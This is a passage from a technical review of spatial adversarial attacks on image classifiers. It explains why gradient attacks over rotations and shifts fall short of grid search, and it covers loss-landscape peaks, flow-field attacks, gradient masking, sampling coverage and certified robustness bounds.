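On CIFAR-10, the standard network's accuracy under the worst shift rises from 66.17% to 83.38% with the border, but its accuracy under the worst rotation falls from 24.71% to 12.44%. The gain under shifts suggests that lost content explains some of the errors there. The networks with and without the border were trained separately, so the border isn't the only difference between them.

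The black canvas keeps the content, but the background still looks unnatural because the outline of the photograph moves against black. Engstrom and colleagues tested the filling separately on CIFAR-10 by replacing the black with a mirror image of the picture. The standard network's grid accuracy is low either way, at 8.08% with black filling and 5.37% with mirrored filling. The filling clearly matters for a network they trained on rotated and shifted images with black filling. Its grid accuracy is 59.87% when the attacker's images also have black filling, but 40.55% when they have mirrored filling. MNIST digits already stand on black, so the filling is invisible, and grid search still fools the standard network on most of them.

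Shifman and Weiss found that border effects persist even in networks built to be invariant to wrap-around shifts. A realistic one-pixel shift, in which a strip of the scene leaves on one side and a new strip enters on the other, can still fool these networks 11% of the time. All these tests measure accuracy or changes in the output rather than the loss. Engstrom and colleagues report no loss plots for bordered or mirrored images, so it remains unclear whether borders add peaks to the loss landscape or raise the loss over large parts of it.

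### Moved images do not form a smooth surface

An image with a million pixels can be treated as a point in a million-dimensional space, with one dimension for each pixel value. As the angle and the two shifts vary, this point traces out a three-dimensional set called an image manifold. *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* (Wakin, Donoho and colleagues, 2005) proved that if the image has sharp edges and unlimited resolution, this kind of set is not smooth anywhere, meaning that it has no tangent plane at any point.

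The reason is visible in a single straight edge of length 1 between a white area and a black one. When the edge moves sideways by δ, it sweeps over an area δ, in which the brightness changes by 1. The squared ℓ2 distance between the old and the new image is therefore δ, and the distance itself is √δ. The rate of change is the distance divided by the movement:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\delta}}{\delta}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

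This rate is 10 for a movement of 0.01 and 100 for a movement of 0.0001. Because it grows without limit as δ shrinks instead of settling on a fixed value, the derivative does not exist. Wakin and colleagues show that no other choice of parameters removes the problem.

Wakin and colleagues also fitted approximate tangent planes to images of a moving disc after blurring them by various amounts. Each time the width of the blur is halved, the plane turns by about 27° into new dimensions, so the planes never converge. In an image made of pixels the turning has to stop eventually, but they report that it continues down to the finest scale.

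At a sharp edge, a linear prediction of pixel values is exact for one pixel of movement and wrong after that. Suppose a white area spreads to the right across black columns, with bilinear interpolation. During the first pixel of movement, only column 1 changes, from 0 to 1, and during the second, only column 2 does. A linear prediction from the start, extended to two pixels, would set column 1 to 2, twice as bright as white, and leave column 2 black. Edges in photographs are softer, so a linear prediction holds for somewhat longer.

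Edges that leave the frame cause another break in smoothness. Wakin and colleagues consider a white square sliding to the right. While the square is fully inside the frame, its left and right edges both move, but once the right edge reaches the border, only the left edge still moves. The direction in which the image changes then turns abruptly by 45°, and blurring doesn't remove this turn.

They were studying image registration. They conclude that Newton's method, which uses local slopes and curvatures to move towards an optimum, will generally fail on such images. It works if the program blurs the images heavily at first and then less at each step. In a test on 256 × 256 images of a disc, four such steps reduced a position error of about 63 pixels to far less than a thousandth of a pixel.

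The result of Wakin and colleagues implies that the gradient reliably describes the effect of a movement only over a distance of about a pixel, or the width of a soft edge. A full-length step in the attack of Engstrom and colleagues includes 0.6° of rotation. On CIFAR-10, the attack stays within that distance, since this rotation moves a pixel 16 places from the centre by only 0.17 pixels. On ImageNet, it moves a pixel halfway along the edge of the image by about 1.6 pixels, so a single step can go too far for the gradient to be reliable. The lack of tangent planes in a set of images doesn't by itself give the loss many peaks, however. For example, the total brightness of a disc moving inside the frame stays constant although the set of its images is nowhere smooth.

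## Why does the gradient mislead in three parameters when it works in thousands?

An attack that follows the gradient uphill usually ends on a nearby peak of the loss. With thousands of free pixel values this matters little, because some direction nearly always leads further up, and the peaks that different runs reach are about equally high. With one angle and two shifts, the peaks differ in height, so a run can get stuck on a low one. Engstrom and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, writing that the small number of dimensions "seems" to make non-concavity a crucial obstacle. Most of the evidence fits it, but some fits another explanation equally well, that pixel attacks change the image very little while a 30° rotation changes it a lot.

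### What goes into the slope

Write gᵢ for the effect of pixel value i on the loss, and rᵢ for the rate at which that pixel value changes as the image turns. The formula for the slope along the angle then shortens to

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}=\sum_i g_i\,r_i$$

A pixel attack uses the same gᵢ but chooses the change to each pixel freely. If it moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises by about ε Σ|gᵢ|, a sum with no negative terms. In a rotation, the picture fixes the rᵢ, so some of the products gᵢrᵢ are positive and others negative, and they partly cancel.

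Suppose that all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image affect the loss equally and change equally fast as the image rotates, but that the signs of the effects and the changes are unrelated. A pixel attack then raises the loss by 3,072 units, while a rotation raises or lowers it by about √3072, or 55. Real images are less random than this, but the slope of the loss along the angle can still be a small difference between two large sums, and a little more rotation may then reverse its sign.

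With bilinear interpolation, each rᵢ also depends only on a few adjacent pixels of the original. A sampling point 14 pixels from the centre moves 0.24 pixels per degree. After 5° it has moved 1.2 pixels and no longer lies between the pixels that determined the slope. On a 299 × 299 ImageNet image, a sampling point 140 pixels from the centre moves 12 pixels in 5°. The initial slope is exact for a tiny turn but contains no information about the pixels further along the path.

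Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*, studied this weakness in networks that learn to align images. They replaced the bilinear slope with one measured over a wider area. Their program picks eight random points around each sampling point, fits a plane to the brightness at those points and uses the plane's slope. In one test they moved a window away from the centre of a photograph and checked whether the gradient pointed back. It did so from further away with the new slope than with bilinear interpolation.

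In 80 alignment trials with random rotations, shifts and changes of size, the wider slope aligned the images markedly better, even at full resolution. Scattering the points more widely let the alignment succeed from further away but made the final position less accurate. On MNIST, where the digits have almost no texture, classifiers trained with either method had a 1.4% error rate.

These experiments concern alignment and training, and an attacker would probably get only part of the benefit, because a wider slope changes only the rᵢ. The gᵢ and the jumps that subsampling causes both come from the network.

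### Restarting a pixel attack 100,000 times

Pixel attacks might fail for the same reason if the loss over pixel values also has many peaks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points within the allowed ℓ∞ distance of each image and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. They did this for a normally trained network and for one trained to resist such attacks.

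For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, but the runs reached different peaks. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. On the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. The landscape therefore has a great many peaks, and almost any of them is good enough for an attacker.

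Five images per dataset is a small sample. Mądry and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be a few isolated, much higher peaks that gradient runs don't reach. Nobody can check this with a grid over the pixels, so it is harder to know how far a pixel attack falls short of the worst case than it is for a rotation attack.

Later tests found that restarts help pixel attacks somewhat. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports an outside evaluation of a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist pixel attacks. On 1,000 test images, a single 100-step run reduced accuracy to 57.2%, and 1,000 random starts of 100 steps each reduced it to 52.9%. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) tried 1, 10 and 100 starts on its three strongest ImageNet models and calls them all "quite robust" to the extra starts. *Understanding Sensitivity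 of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three starts per image raised the attack's success rate against vision transformers on every dataset it used.

The peaks therefore differ in quality. But 999 more starts gained about four percentage points in the CIFAR-10 evaluation, whereas a single gradient run over rotations and shifts falls 60 points short of grid search on the standard CIFAR-10 network. The comparison is rough because the two networks were trained differently.

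### What is known about peaks in random landscapes

A point where the gradient is zero can be a peak, a trough or a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. It is a peak only if the loss falls in every direction. If the loss were equally likely to rise or fall in each independent direction, then with three parameters one in eight of these points would be a peak, compared with one in 2³⁰⁷² with 3,072 parameters.

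The coin toss turns out to be a good guide in low dimensions. Azaïs and Delmas (2019), in *Mean number and correlation function of critical points of isotropic Gaussian fields*, calculated the exact shares for a standard kind of random landscape, in which heights follow a bell curve and the statistics are the same at every point and in every direction. Peaks make up a quarter of the stationary points in two dimensions. In three dimensions the share is

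$$\frac{29-6\sqrt{6}}{116}\approx 12.3\%$$

against 12.5% for the coin toss. For a large number of dimensions N, the formulas of Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, imply that the share shrinks roughly as e⁻ᴺ, which is faster still.

The rarity of peaks doesn't by itself help the attacker, because a climb normally passes the saddles and still ends on a peak. The attacker's success depends on how high the peaks are. Bray and Dean found that in many dimensions, the height of a stationary point almost determines how many directions lead down from it. They studied minima in physical systems, but the result also applies to peaks, because a random landscape of this kind has the same statistics upside down. Nearly all low stationary points have some way up, and the peaks gather around one typical height. *Landscape k-complexity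 of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (2025) derives a similar layering, in which one extreme of height has only minima, the next layer also has saddles with a single downward direction, and so on.

In Bray and Dean's results, the spread of peak heights, relative to the typical height, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions. If this held for as few as 3 dimensions, the relative spread would be at least 32 times smaller in 3,072 dimensions than in 3.

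The calculation describes averages as N grows without limit, so it doesn't predict what happens with three parameters. A network's loss isn't a Gaussian landscape, and some pixels matter far more than others. A pixel attack also searches a small region with hard edges, and many of its end points probably lie on those edges, where the gradient isn't zero. Bray and Dean calculate a length below which a region almost surely contains no minimum and, by symmetry, no peak. The theory makes the clustering that Mądry and colleagues observed unsurprising, but it doesn't explain it for actual networks.

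### An example on a 60° range

Suppose there is a single parameter, an angle between −30° and 30°, and only one peak in the loss is high enough to fool the classifier. Gradient ascent reaches this peak only from starting angles within a 6° range, and otherwise leads to a lower peak. The classifier errs across a 4° range around the top of the high peak.

A gradient run from a random angle succeeds with probability 6/60, or 10%, compared with 4/60, or 6.7%, for a random angle without gradient steps. A grid with 2° spacing always succeeds, because any stretch of 4° contains at least two grid points. The compute estimates below assume 200 gradient steps per run, each equivalent to two to three forward passes.

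| Search | Chance of success | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient run | 10% | 400–600 |
| Ten gradient runs | 65% | 4,000–6,000 |
| Ten random angles | 50% | 10 |
| Grid of 31 angles | 100% | 31 |

The gradient helps in this example. A gradient run is 1.5 times as likely to succeed as a random angle, because it can start outside the range of angles that fool the model and still end inside it. But it takes at least 400 times as much computation as trying a random angle.

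Gradient runs become more worthwhile as the number of parameters grows. If the region around the peak were a box with the same proportions along every axis, the advantage of a gradient run over a random draw would be 1.5ᴺ for N parameters. With three parameters that is 3.4, which is too small to justify the extra computation. With fifteen it passes 400, which is enough, and with a hundred it is about 4 × 10¹⁷. Real peaks aren't boxes, so the threshold of fifteen shouldn't be taken literally.

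The example also makes the gradient look more useful than it was in some of the measurements. On the standard ImageNet network, the gradient steps barely improved on a random start.

### Moving every pixel separately

Gradient attacks succeed with spatial changes that have many parameters, as we would expect if the number of parameters is what matters. In a gradient attack that Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2018, each pixel gets its own small displacement. This flow field has two numbers per pixel, or 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image, which is too many for a grid search. Xiao and colleagues kept the deformation smooth by adding a penalty to the loss.

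*Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) replaces the penalty with a hard limit of 0.3 pixels on how far any pixel may move. The attack starts from a random flow field, computes the gradient for every displacement vector, rescales each gradient to the same length, and takes 20 steps. On a normally trained network, it lowers accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1% on CIFAR-10, from 79.0% to 0.0% on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, and from 97.2% to 7.3% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

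Zhang and Wang note that their result contrasts with that of Engstrom and colleagues. Zhang and Wang's attack also uses bilinear interpolation, so interpolation alone doesn't make gradient attacks fail.

The result supports the argument from dimension but doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because the flow field also moves the image much less. A sampling point that moves 0.3 pixels often stays between the same adjacent pixels, so the slope at the start remains accurate. A 30° rotation moves the outer pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by about 8 pixels. Zhang and Wang's limit would allow a rotation of only about 1°, based on how far the pixels in the middle of each edge move.

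Running the gradient attack on rotations of at most 1°, or on flow fields with a limit of 8 pixels, could separate the two explanations, but neither study reports such a test. In Theau and Ducoffe's experiment on runway photographs, the gradient attack did no better than random search even when the limit was 2°. But in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, a 2° rotation still moves the pixels at the edge by 17 pixels.

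Having few parameters is not enough to make the gradient attack fail. When the attacker in *TSS* could vary only brightness and contrast, the gradient attack was far stronger than random draws. The chain rule suggests why. A change of brightness adds the same amount to every pixel value, so the rᵢ stay the same over the whole range, except at pixels that are already fully black or white. In a rotation, the rᵢ change with every pixel that a sampling point passes. The gradient therefore seems to fail when there are few parameters and the landscape is also rugged, and large movements help make it rugged.

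### Does adding a flow field remove the peaks?

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) combined the two kinds of spatial attack. The combined attack applies an affine transformation, which covers rotation, shift, scaling and shear with six numbers, and then adds a flow field. On CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent adjusts all 2,054 parameters together. After plotting the loss, Sun, Li and Lin concluded that the combination largely relieves the non-concavity that Engstrom and colleagues had found for rotation and translation alone.

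The plots don't support this as a claim about rotations and shifts. Sun and colleagues used a method designed to plot a network's loss over its weights. It picks two random directions in the space of all parameters, rescales them and plots the loss on the plane they span. Moving across such a plane changes all 2,048 displacements and all six affine numbers at once, in fixed proportions. The loss can look smooth on this plane and still be rugged on the slice along angle and shift.

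That slice can't change, because with every displacement set to zero, the combined attack produces the same rotated and shifted images as before, with the same losses. A landscape with even one non-concave slice is not concave, so adding parameters can never make this one concave.

The close-up plots are also weaker evidence than they seem. Sun and colleagues describe the surface as highly convex (curving upwards like a bowl) near the starting point and concave around the end point. Every direction out of a bowl leads up, which helps with the first steps, but different directions may end at different heights. Any smooth peak is concave near its top, whether the peak is high or low.

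The flow field can give the attack a way past a low peak in the loss. At an angle where turning either way lowers the loss, displacing a few pixels may still raise it, so the attack keeps climbing. It then ends on an image that is both rotated and deformed. Allowing both changes is a legitimate threat model, but an error on such an image doesn't prove that some rotation and shift alone would fool the classifier.

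### Was the optimiser merely poor?

Engstrom and colleagues tested only one plain version of the gradient attack, and several repairs are available.

The simplest of these is to use more starts, but in the rotation test in *TSS*, the gradient attack's advantage over random angles shrank as the number of tries grew.

The step size may also matter. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) report in *WITCHcraft* that pixel attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to it. Drawing the step size at random made their attack stronger on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation. In Theau and Ducoffe's experiment, however, the gradient attack still failed with an adaptive step size.

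Momentum adds a share of the previous step to each new one, which can carry the search across a dip. If that share is 0.9 and the slope keeps its direction, the steps grow to ten times their normal length. In Engstrom and colleagues' set-up, a full-length step would grow from 0.6° to 6°, which is enough to leave a low peak but also enough to jump over the 4° fooling stretch in the example above.

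Flat regions need a different remedy. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) traced some failures of pixel attacks to losses so close to zero that the gradient is unusable.

Lee and Chandrakasan therefore aimed the attack at the second most likely label, for which the loss is large and the gradient is strong. On one small CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the accuracy under projected gradient descent from 6.26% to 0.10%. The same change might help considerably on rotated MNIST digits, where the plots show large flat areas.

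However, it wouldn't remove low peaks. With two labels, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct label's score minus the wrong one's. The network computes its probabilities from these scores. The cross-entropy rises whenever m falls, so it peaks at exactly the angles where m has a local minimum. Any other loss that always rises as m falls peaks at the same angles. With more labels, the peaks can shift a little.

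Smoothing changes the peaks themselves. An optimiser could blur the image heavily at first and less later, as Wakin and colleagues did for alignment, or use the wider slope of Jiang and colleagues. If smoothing widened the stretch in the example from 6° to 20°, ten gradient runs would succeed 98% of the time. But smoothing also lowers narrow peaks, and if the fooling peak is narrower than its neighbours, the smoothed slope may lead away from it.

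A last fix is to count a run as successful if any of the 200 transformed images it evaluates fools the classifier, even if the final one does not. This needs no extra computation and would prevent the attack from ending up weaker than its own starting points.

None of these studies combines the repairs and compares the result with a full grid over rotations and shifts, so it is unknown how much of the 60-point gap on CIFAR-10 a well-tuned gradient attack would close. It would have to do so with little compute, since the grid needs only 775 forward passes. Several of the repairs also make the attack more like the methods it is compared with, because extra starts, long steps and counting every success all mean trying more scattered points.

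### Is this gradient masking?

Gradient masking means that a classifier's gradients are of little use to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist within the limits. Researchers know it mainly from defences that appeared to work until someone attacked them in another way. One symptom, which Lee and Chandrakasan cite from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), is that a black-box attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs, beats a white-box attack, which also uses the gradients. Grid search is a black-box attack, and it beat the gradient attack on all thirteen of Engstrom and colleagues' classifiers, so by that symptom they all have masked gradients.

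Yet no defence hides the gradient here. Most of the thirteen networks had ordinary training, some of it with rotated and shifted images. This doesn't rule out masking, because Lee and Chandrakasan found it in undefended networks too. Large weights can inflate the scores until the loss is almost zero. Small changes to the image can also switch parts of the network on or off, so the gradient describes a slightly different network from the one that processes the altered image. In one of their networks, a single gradient step on the pixels switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and changed which value was largest in 20.6% of the max-pooling windows. A large rotation alters the pixels far more than that step did, so it probably causes more switching, though Lee and Chandrakasan didn't measure this.

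The flat regions on MNIST therefore resemble the kind of masking that Lee and Chandrakasan describe. An attacker can often undo masking by computing the gradient in a better way, as the fall from 6.26% to 0.10% illustrates. The low peaks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are a different problem, because even a perfectly accurate gradient can lead to a peak that doesn't fool the classifier. The attacker then has to search more of the range.

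## How close do random sampling and grids come to the true worst case?

Ten random transformations fall well short of the worst case. On the standard classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues tested, grid search causes errors on at least another 17% of the test images for CIFAR-10, 16% for ImageNet and 47% for MNIST. The grid seems to come much closer. When Yang and colleagues used nearly ten times as many grid points on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only another one to two and a half percentage points. To prove what happens between the grid points, researchers need a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change, and the limits they can compute for deep networks are usually far too high to be useful.

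### Why do so many images survive ten random tries?

Trying ten random transformations per image instead of one lowers the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 60.93% to 20.13%. If the same fraction of the allowed transformations fooled the classifier on every image, accuracy after ten tries would be 0.6093¹⁰, or 0.7%. On ImageNet, the measured accuracy after ten tries is 47.83%, while the same calculation gives 1.0%.

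The calculation goes wrong because it averages p over the images before raising anything to the tenth power. Suppose two images have p = 10% and p = 70%. Their average is 40%, and an image with p = 40% survives ten tries 0.6% of the time. But the first image survives 35% of the time and the second almost never, so the average survival rate is 17%. Differences between images always raise the accuracy above the calculated value, and larger differences raise it more.

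An image that the network gets wrong unmodified will probably stay wrong under most transformations, and one it gets right at every grid point will rarely fail under a random transformation. Suppose that images of the first kind always fail, those of the second kind never do, and all the others share a single value of p. To match the measured accuracy under one random transformation, p must then be 7% on MNIST, 35% on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet. The table compares both calculations with the measured accuracy, in percent.

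| Standard classifier | One random | Ten tries, same p for all | Ten tries, three groups | Ten tries, measured | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.23 | 55.2 | 61.8 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.93 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| ImageNet | 63.39 | 1.0 | 33.0 | 47.83 | 31.42 |

The three-group figures are still 12 to 16 points too low, so p must vary a lot even among the images that the network classifies correctly when unmodified but misclassifies somewhere on the grid. Training on rotated and shifted images doesn't remove this variation. The CIFAR-10 network trained with 30° augmentation has 90.92% accuracy on a single random transformation. If p were the same for every image, its accuracy on the worst of ten would be 39%, but it is 79.92%.

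The measured accuracies also imply a minimum share of images that are hard to fool. If p, the chance that one random try fools the model, is 20% or more for an image, the model classifies that image correctly on all ten tries at most 10.7% of the time. The measured accuracies are high enough that at least 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, 41% of the ImageNet images and 70% of the MNIST images must have a p below 20%.

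### Which images does random sampling miss?

Random sampling misses images that fail under only a few transformations. On MNIST, many of these failures need a rotation and a shift at the same time. Engstrom and colleagues' grid of pure rotations fools the standard network on 29% of digits and their grid of pure shifts on 10%, while the full grid, which combines the two, fools it on 74%. The two smaller grids together fool it on at most 39%, so more than a third of all digits fail only under a combination.

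Combinations of large changes fill a small part of the range. Suppose a digit is misread only when it turns clockwise by at least 20° and moves at least 1.5 pixels both right and down. These combinations cover a sixth of the angles and a quarter of the shifts along each axis, so they make up 1/96, or about 1%, of the allowed transformations. Ten random tries will include at least one of them about 10% of the time.

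The grid has an advantage over random sampling because it includes the end points of each range. Of its 775 points, 514 have at least one parameter at its limit, whereas a random draw practically never lands exactly on a limit. In the example, 24 grid points fall inside the region, about three times as many as you would expect from the region's share of the range. The grid will beat an equal number of random draws if classifiers fail mostly under extreme transformations, which seems likely, though these accuracy figures don't establish it.

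### How many random tries would be enough?

To fool the classifier on an image with probability 95%, the attacker needs (1 − p)^k to be at most 0.05, which gives

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small p this is close to 3/p.

| Share of transformations that fool the classifier | Success with 10 tries | Tries needed for 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
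| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

With 775 random draws, the same number of forward passes as the full grid, random sampling has at least a 95% chance of finding a failure on any image where p is about 0.4% or more. An evaluator who can run the full grid could therefore use random draws instead and still find most failures.

Whether the grid finds a fooling region depends on the region's shape as well as its size, while for random sampling only the size matters. A box-shaped region that extends over 2° of rotation and 1.5 pixels of each shift always contains a point of the CIFAR-10 grid. It makes up only 1/480 of the range, and 775 random draws would miss it 20% of the time. Now suppose the classifier fails for all rotations between 20° and 30° combined with horizontal shifts between 0.05 and 1.45 pixels, whatever the vertical shift. This slab is nearly twenty times as large, at 3.9% of the range, but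 the grid misses it because it lies entirely between two neighbouring grid values of the horizontal shift (0 and 1.5 pixels). Ten random draws would find it a third of the time, and 775 would find it almost certainly, so running both searches covers both cases.

### How coarse is the grid?

Engstrom and colleagues' grid is finer in angle than in shift. On CIFAR-10, a 2° step moves a point that is 16 pixels from the centre by 0.56 pixels, while neighbouring shifts are 1.5 pixels apart. On ImageNet, neighbouring shifts are 12 pixels apart.

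Relative to image width, the ImageNet grid is no coarser than the CIFAR-10 grid (a spacing of 4.0% against 4.7%). The two would be about equally thorough if the classifier's output depended only on where the object sits in the frame, but Azulay and Weiss found that networks also react to single-pixel shifts. The ImageNet grid tries 25 of the 49 × 49 = 2,401 whole-pixel shifts within the limits, or about 1%. The ImageNet grid accuracies are therefore probably looser upper bounds than the CIFAR-10 ones. The standard ImageNet network's 31.42% could also fall further than the standard CIFAR-10 network's 2.80%.

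Yang and colleagues tested the effect of grid resolution by comparing the usual 775 points with a grid of 7,500, which has ten values for each shift and 75 for the angle. If both grids include the end points, the spacing shrinks from 1.5 to 0.67 pixels for shifts and from 2° to 0.81° for angles. They used three datasets of small images and networks from three training methods, all of which train on the worst of ten random transformations.

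| Dataset | Training method | 775 points | 7,500 points | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Worst-of-10, mixed with unmodified images | 88.83 | 88.02 | 0.81 |
| SVHN | Worst-of-10 only | 89.75 | 89.29 | 0.46 |
| SVHN | Worst-of-10, mixed, with a penalty for changed outputs | 92.17 | 91.79 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10, mixed with unmodified images | 68.14 | 65.69 | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 only | 70.35 | 68.28 | 2.07 |
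| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10, mixed, with a penalty for changed outputs | 75.89 | 74.58 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst-of-10, mixed with unmodified images | 35.93 | 33.62 | 2.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst-of-10 only | 38.21 | 36.04 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst-of-10, mixed, with a penalty for changed outputs | 49.30 | 47.95 | 1.35 |

Yang and colleagues call the reductions minor and used the coarser grid for everything else. This is reasonable for comparing attacks, since two points is small compared with the 60-point gap between the gradient attack and grid search on the standard CIFAR-10 network. The finer grid also doesn't change the ranking of the three training methods on any dataset. But the coarse grid is less reliable for estimating robust accuracy. About one in sixteen of the images that the first CIFAR-100 network seemed to classify robustly failed on the finer grid.

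The finer grid may also understate how much extra points can improve the attack. If both grids use evenly spaced values that include the end points, they share only 12 transformations, and the finer one doesn't contain the unmodified image. Some images may fail on the coarse grid but survive the fine one, so counting a failure on either could give a lower accuracy than the fine grid alone. The paper also reports two 775-point accuracies for the CIFAR-10 network trained on worst-of-10 alone, 70.35% in this comparison and 71.17% elsewhere. It doesn't explain the difference, which is more than a third of the drop that the finer grid produced.

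The test leaves out ImageNet and networks with ordinary training, where the output may vary more between grid points. It also uses only two resolutions, which is too few to determine what accuracy would approach as the grid spacing goes to zero.

### What would rule out a failure between grid points?

A grid can prove something about the points in between only if the classifier's output can't change too fast. Mathematicians express this with a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on the rate of change. In the form that Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, give, a function f of the transformation parameters κ satisfies

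$$|f(\kappa)-f(\kappa_0)|\le L\,\|\kappa-\kappa_0\|$$

for any two settings κ and κ₀. For a classifier, the useful f is the margin, meaning the correct label's score minus the highest other score. The prediction is right as long as the margin is positive.

If a grid covers only rotation, with angles 2° apart, every angle is within 1° of a grid angle. If the margin can change by at most 0.5 per degree and its lowest value on the grid is 0.8, it stays at 0.3 or above everywhere, so the image is provably robust. If the best available limit is 5 per degree, the same measurements no longer prove robustness, and the grid has to be ten times finer to give the same guarantee. With three parameters, making the grid ten times finer along every axis increases it from 775 points to 41 × 41 × 301, or about 506,000.

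Wang and colleagues prove that under bilinear interpolation, pixel values change at a bounded rate as the transformation parameters change. If the network's output also changes at a bounded rate as the pixels change, then L is finite. Their search method, GeoRobust, divides the parameter range into boxes and keeps splitting the most promising ones. It doesn't need the value of L, which is convenient for an attack, but without that value, no finite number of evaluations can rule out a worse transformation.

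The network's rate of change is the harder part to bound. A simple method is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs and multiply these factors, but the resulting bound can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles differences in direction A and halves them in direction B, and the next layer does the opposite. Each can stretch a difference by a factor of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, even though together they leave every difference unchanged. With ten such pairs, the bound is 2²⁰, about a million, while the true factor is still 1.

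Real networks don't cancel so neatly, but the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, and the excess multiplies with depth. The limit must also allow for every unit that might switch on, including those that stay off for the given image. Some of the steepness is real, though. If a one-pixel shift changes a network's label, the margin falls quickly, so even the exact L would require a fine grid.

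### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

Certification methods get around this problem by working on short stretches of the range, where they can bound the possible images much more tightly. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe one called Super-DeepG. For a rotation it works like this:

1. Split the range of angles into short intervals, for example of 1°.
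2. Rotate the image to several sampled angles within an interval. For each pixel, fit one straight line that stays below all the sampled values and another that stays above them.
3. Move the two lines apart by a safety margin, because the pixel value may cross them between samples. The margin follows from a Lipschitz constant for the pixel value, so the network plays no part in it.
4. Work through the network layer by layer to find the lowest and highest score that each label could get for any image between the lines.
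5. Certify the interval if the correct label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score.

An image counts as certified only if all its intervals pass. On the first 100 MNIST test images and rotations of up to 30°, the method certifies 98%. The network also classifies 98% of the unmodified images correctly. These two figures are the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the robust accuracy on these images is exactly 98%, which no grid could establish, however fine.

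On one CIFAR-10 network, the upper and lower bounds on worst-case accuracy don't meet, even for rotations of at most 10°. The network classifies 74% of the unmodified images correctly, and Super-DeepG certifies 65%. Another method, FGV, takes longer and certifies only 23%, and shrinking its intervals to two millionths of a degree doesn't help. Both methods were applied to the same network, so the 42-point difference comes from FGV's looser bounds.

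Longer intervals also reduce the certified share, which fell from 98% to 86% when Cohen and colleagues lengthened them from 1° to 6° on MNIST. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) bounds each pixel with several line segments instead of one. This method reaches 91% with 6° intervals but takes about 25 times as long per image. All these results are for rotation alone. Cohen and colleagues certify shifts separately, on MNIST and only up to one pixel.

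### How far apart are the certified and attacked accuracies?

*TSS* reports both kinds of accuracy for the same networks. It certifies its smoothed classifiers, which here vote over copies of the image with random noise added to the pixels. If the winning label's share of the vote is at least p_A and the runner-up's is at most p_B, then no change to the pixels with an ℓ2 size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

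can alter the outcome. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32. The vote thus supplies the limit on the output's rate of change that is so hard to get from the layers. It remains to show that every rotated image lies within R of one at a sampled angle where the vote is right.

*TSS* does this with two levels of sampling. It runs the classifier only at the coarser level and just compares pixels at the finer one. Its CIFAR-10 example uses 556 angles at the coarser level and 200 finer samples in each interval. The vote at each angle may need up to 10,000 noisy copies, so the proof for one image can take up to 5.6 million forward passes, about 7,000 times as many as the grid search. *TSS* usually needs far fewer, because it stops as soon as the result is clear.

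The table gives results on 500 test images per dataset. The attacked accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any attack in *TSS*.

| Dataset and rotation limit | Certified | Attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 97.4 | 98.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 70.6 | 76.4 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 63.6 | 69.2 | 5.6 |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 7.4 |

The robust accuracy of the smoothed CIFAR-10 network at ±30° is therefore between 63.6% and 69.2%. For the 28 images that make up the difference, the attacks found no rotation that fooled the network, but the proof didn't rule one out. These figures don't apply to Engstrom and colleagues' classifiers, because *TSS* allows no shifts in this test and blackens everything outside the largest centred circle, so rotating an image adds no new black corners. The certificates are also statistical, with a 0.1% chance of error.

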